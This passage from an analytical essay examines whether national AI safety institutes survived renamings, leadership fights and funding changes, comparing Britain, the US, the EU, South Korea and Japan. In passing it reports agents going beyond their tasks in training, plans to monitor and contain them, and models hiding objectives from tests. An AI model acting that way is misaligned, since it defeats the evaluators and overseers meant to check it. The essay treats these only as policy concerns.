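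But the evidence does not support the more specific claim that the institutes moved away from catastrophic risks. Biological weapons and large cyberattacks are catastrophic risks, and both institutes test for them before companies release their models. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that this kind of testing has expanded, and name the British institute as one of the bodies behind the expansion. Their examples show that governments now talk about the work differently and that some milder harms were dropped from the list.

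On the other reading, the renamings allowed technical staff to stay in government under leaders who distrusted the word "safety". Paul Christiano, who led the American institute's testing from April 2024, was still its head of AI safety in mid-2026. Two people familiar with the renamed institute told Transformer that it was continuing its testing and research as before. If a minister had closed the institute in 2025 because of its name, the government would have had to recruit such people again a year later, when Mythos appeared, and would probably have failed, given what AI companies pay.

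The American centre has even returned to the risk of losing control of an AI system, which was on the British institute's first list in 2023. The centre's mandate covers only demonstrable risks and does not give loss of control as an example, but the attack on Hugging Face made that risk demonstrable. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans for voluntary principles on what to do when a highly capable agent goes beyond its task during training or testing. NIST also intends to bring companies together to discuss how to monitor and contain such agents.

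The case for adaptation is therefore strong for the testing but much weaker for the public's ability to learn from it. A testing body that cannot publish may still help a company fix its model or warn a minister, but it no longer gives researchers, other governments or voters an independent account of what the model can do. That loss came from the struggle over control in June 2026, a year after the word "safety" was removed from the centre's name, so the renaming is a poor explanation for it.

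### Institutes with a law behind them

The EU AI Office has the firmest legal position of any of these bodies. The European Commission created it by its own decision and could reorganise it in the same way, but the AI Act requires the Commission to supervise general-purpose models until EU legislators change the Act. Developers' duties began in August 2025. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by demanding access to a model and fining its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

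Legal powers do not guarantee that an institution can find out what it needs to know. Seth and Sankarapu compared the evidence that 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments call for with the access that independent testers can obtain. They judge that testers could only partly meet the demand for evidence under the AI Act's rules on the most powerful models. Their main objection is that a model that hides an objective during a test leaves the same record as one without such an objective, so watching its behaviour cannot prove that the objective is absent.

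The ratings are based on the voluntary access that outside testers had in 2024 and 2025. The Commission can demand more access, so the ratings probably understate what the AI Office could learn if it used its full powers. The logical problem remains, at least until researchers can reliably read a model's objectives from its internal workings.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows but does not require the science minister to operate an AI safety institute, so a minister could still let the institute decline. However, both main parties voted for the Act when the National Assembly passed it in December 2024, a month after the institute opened and while President Yoon was facing removal from office for declaring martial law.

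Yoon announced the institute at the summit he co-hosted, and he later left office in disgrace. His rival Lee Jae-myung won the election of June 2025. The institute took part in the network's agent tests the next month, and the network met in Seoul a year later. South Korea never turned against the language of the summits, so its case cannot show which of the two predictions is right. It does show that the institute did not depend on Yoon, and the cross-party vote is a plausible domestic reason.

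Japan has reached a similar result without a law of this kind. Its AI Promotion Act of May 2025 deals with national policy and does not establish the country's AI safety institute, which remains a unit of an existing agency. The institute was founded under Fumio Kishida and has continued under two more prime ministers, the latest of whom wants a much larger staff. An institute that ministers support can grow without a statute, though Japan's was an easier test than Britain's or South Korea's because all three prime ministers came from the same party.

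| Body | Legal basis | Organisation | Money or staff | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None of its own | Continues under a second name | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Tests for severe risks continue; work on bias dropped |
| United States | None; bill before Congress | Continues under a third name, with an acting director | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Testing continues; most assessments of American models unpublished |
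| EU | AI Act | Part of the Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Supervision of models, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, which permits an institute | Part of a state research institute | Within that institute | Research and joint testing continue |
| Japan | None of its own | Unit of an existing agency | About 30 people, with a target of 200 | Work on evaluation methods and guidance continues |

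The table shows no simple relationship between an institute's legal basis and its strength. Neither Britain's institute nor the American centre has a statute, but Britain's has far more money, so the lack of a law cannot by itself explain the American centre's weakness. A statute matters most when ministers lose interest in a body or start to fight over it, which has not yet happened in Britain. A law of the kind Obernolte proposes would have made the American centre harder to abolish, but it might not have stopped the White House from removing Burns or keeping reports secret.

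### No known closures, and few hard tests

None of the ten governments that founded or announced an institute is known to have closed it. Nine of them were still in the international network in July 2026, and the tenth, India, had never joined. Membership is weak evidence that an institute is active, but the Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes also published technical papers that month.

A closure might be hard to notice in countries such as France and India, which each gave a joint name to existing organisations. If those organisations stopped cooperating, they would all still exist, and no minister would need to announce anything. Among the larger bodies, the American centre comes closest to having stalled, but the interruption affects its leadership and publications more than its testing. Some surveys list Germany, Brazil and Kenya as having or planning an institute, but it is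 doubtful whether these institutes ever started, so it would be less accurate to say that they failed to last.

The record is also short. The British institute turned three in November 2026, when Australia's was only a year old. Most of these bodies have never been through a change of governing party, and a change of leadership could do little harm to the EU's unless the law behind it were repealed. The institutes have survived all three handovers so far, which is encouraging, but three cases are far too few to show that they are durable in general.

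### Whether foreign partners protect an institute

Defenders of the seeding view can reasonably reply that, although domestic money pays for an institute, closing it once it has foreign partners and a reputation would embarrass the government and deprive the country of a say in international work. The declarations might therefore help sustain an institute even if the country's leaders never mention the declarations.

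Lutnick kept the American centre's international role when he renamed the centre, and the role is still in its mandate. The centre takes part in the network, and NIST's 2026 news records a joint evaluation with the British institute. An administration hostile to foreign regulation has a use for a technical body that can argue with foreign regulators. This gives the White House a reason to stay represented in international discussions, though that is far from the cooperation leaders described at Seoul.

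Advocates of more money and staff for national institutes have also pointed to better-funded institutes abroad. American experts told the Journal that the US centre had less funding than its foreign counterparts and that the country needed it in order to lead. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that the United States should be able to do the kind of work the British institute does. Japan's ruling party also used the British institute as its benchmark when it asked for more staff. None of them appealed to the Bletchley or Seoul declarations in making the case.

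A government would also lose less by leaving than the reply implies. Kenya and Australia joined the network without institutes, so a government could close its own and send someone from another office. NIST could represent the United States without a separate centre, as it does on many other technical standards. Foreign ties did not visibly protect the American centre's director or its public reports in 2026, or the British institute's access to new models when Washington asked companies to withhold them.

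The centre's relationships with companies seem to have mattered more. OpenAI argued for it inside the administration when its future was most in doubt, and the published accounts of that dispute mention no foreign government doing the same. Those relationships began under Biden with voluntary commitments and testing agreements. The Bletchley summit may have helped a little through the chair's statement on testing, though not through the declaration.

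Diplomats often make such arguments privately, so their absence from the press does not settle the matter. Evidence that foreign opinion mattered would be a memo from early 2025 in which a Commerce or State Department official advised against closing the institute because of what Britain, Japan or the network would think. If officials defended the centre only by citing its testers, its agreements with companies or its usefulness against China, that would point to domestic support instead.
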